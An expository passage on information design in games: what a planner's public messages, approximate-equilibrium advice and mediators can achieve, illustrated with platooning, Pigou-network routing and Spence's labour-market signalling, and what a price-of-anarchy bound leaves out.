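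A planner's messages cannot always eliminate a bad equilibrium. In *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (2026), vehicles save energy by travelling close together, but joining a group has a cost. Nobody gains by joining alone, so there is always an equilibrium in which everyone stays out. Public information therefore cannot improve the worst equilibrium, however favourable the news, and the planner has to rely on drivers settling on a better one.

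Even when nothing is uncertain, a planner can reduce travel time if drivers tolerate slightly slower routes. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) gives an example with ten copies of Pigou's network joined end to end. In equilibrium everybody takes the narrow road in every copy, and each journey takes 10 hours. If a navigation app instead sends each tenth of the drivers along the wide road in a different copy, each journey takes 9.1 hours, only about 1 per cent more than the fastest route. For linear delays and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, such advice can cut total travel time by a fraction of at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The price of anarchy gives a much looser limit of one quarter, whatever the tolerance.

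A planner may also have to get her information from the players. *The power of mediators* considers games in which each player earns exactly what she adds to welfare. A mediator who knows everyone's type can always support the optimum as an equilibrium. If she has to ask the players, who may lie, then in some games she can achieve at most 80 per cent of the optimal welfare.

### What the theorem leaves out

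The theorem limits the gain over full information, but the gain over giving drivers no information has no such limit, as Massicot and Langbort point out. Suppose one of two roads takes a minute and the other takes 100 minutes, regardless of traffic, and drivers don't know which is which. They take 50.5 minutes on average, and telling them which road is faster cuts this to one minute. Yet the price of anarchy is 1 whichever road is faster, because drivers who know which one it is choose optimally.

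The theorem also does not limit how much people waste on revealing information themselves. In Spence's labour market, suppose an official could certify every worker's productivity for free. Nobody would need education, so the price of anarchy with known types would be 1, and no other disclosure could do better. Without the official, the price of anarchy with known types is still 1, but able workers waste half of their wage gain on education in the least-cost separating equilibrium, and all of it in the costliest one.
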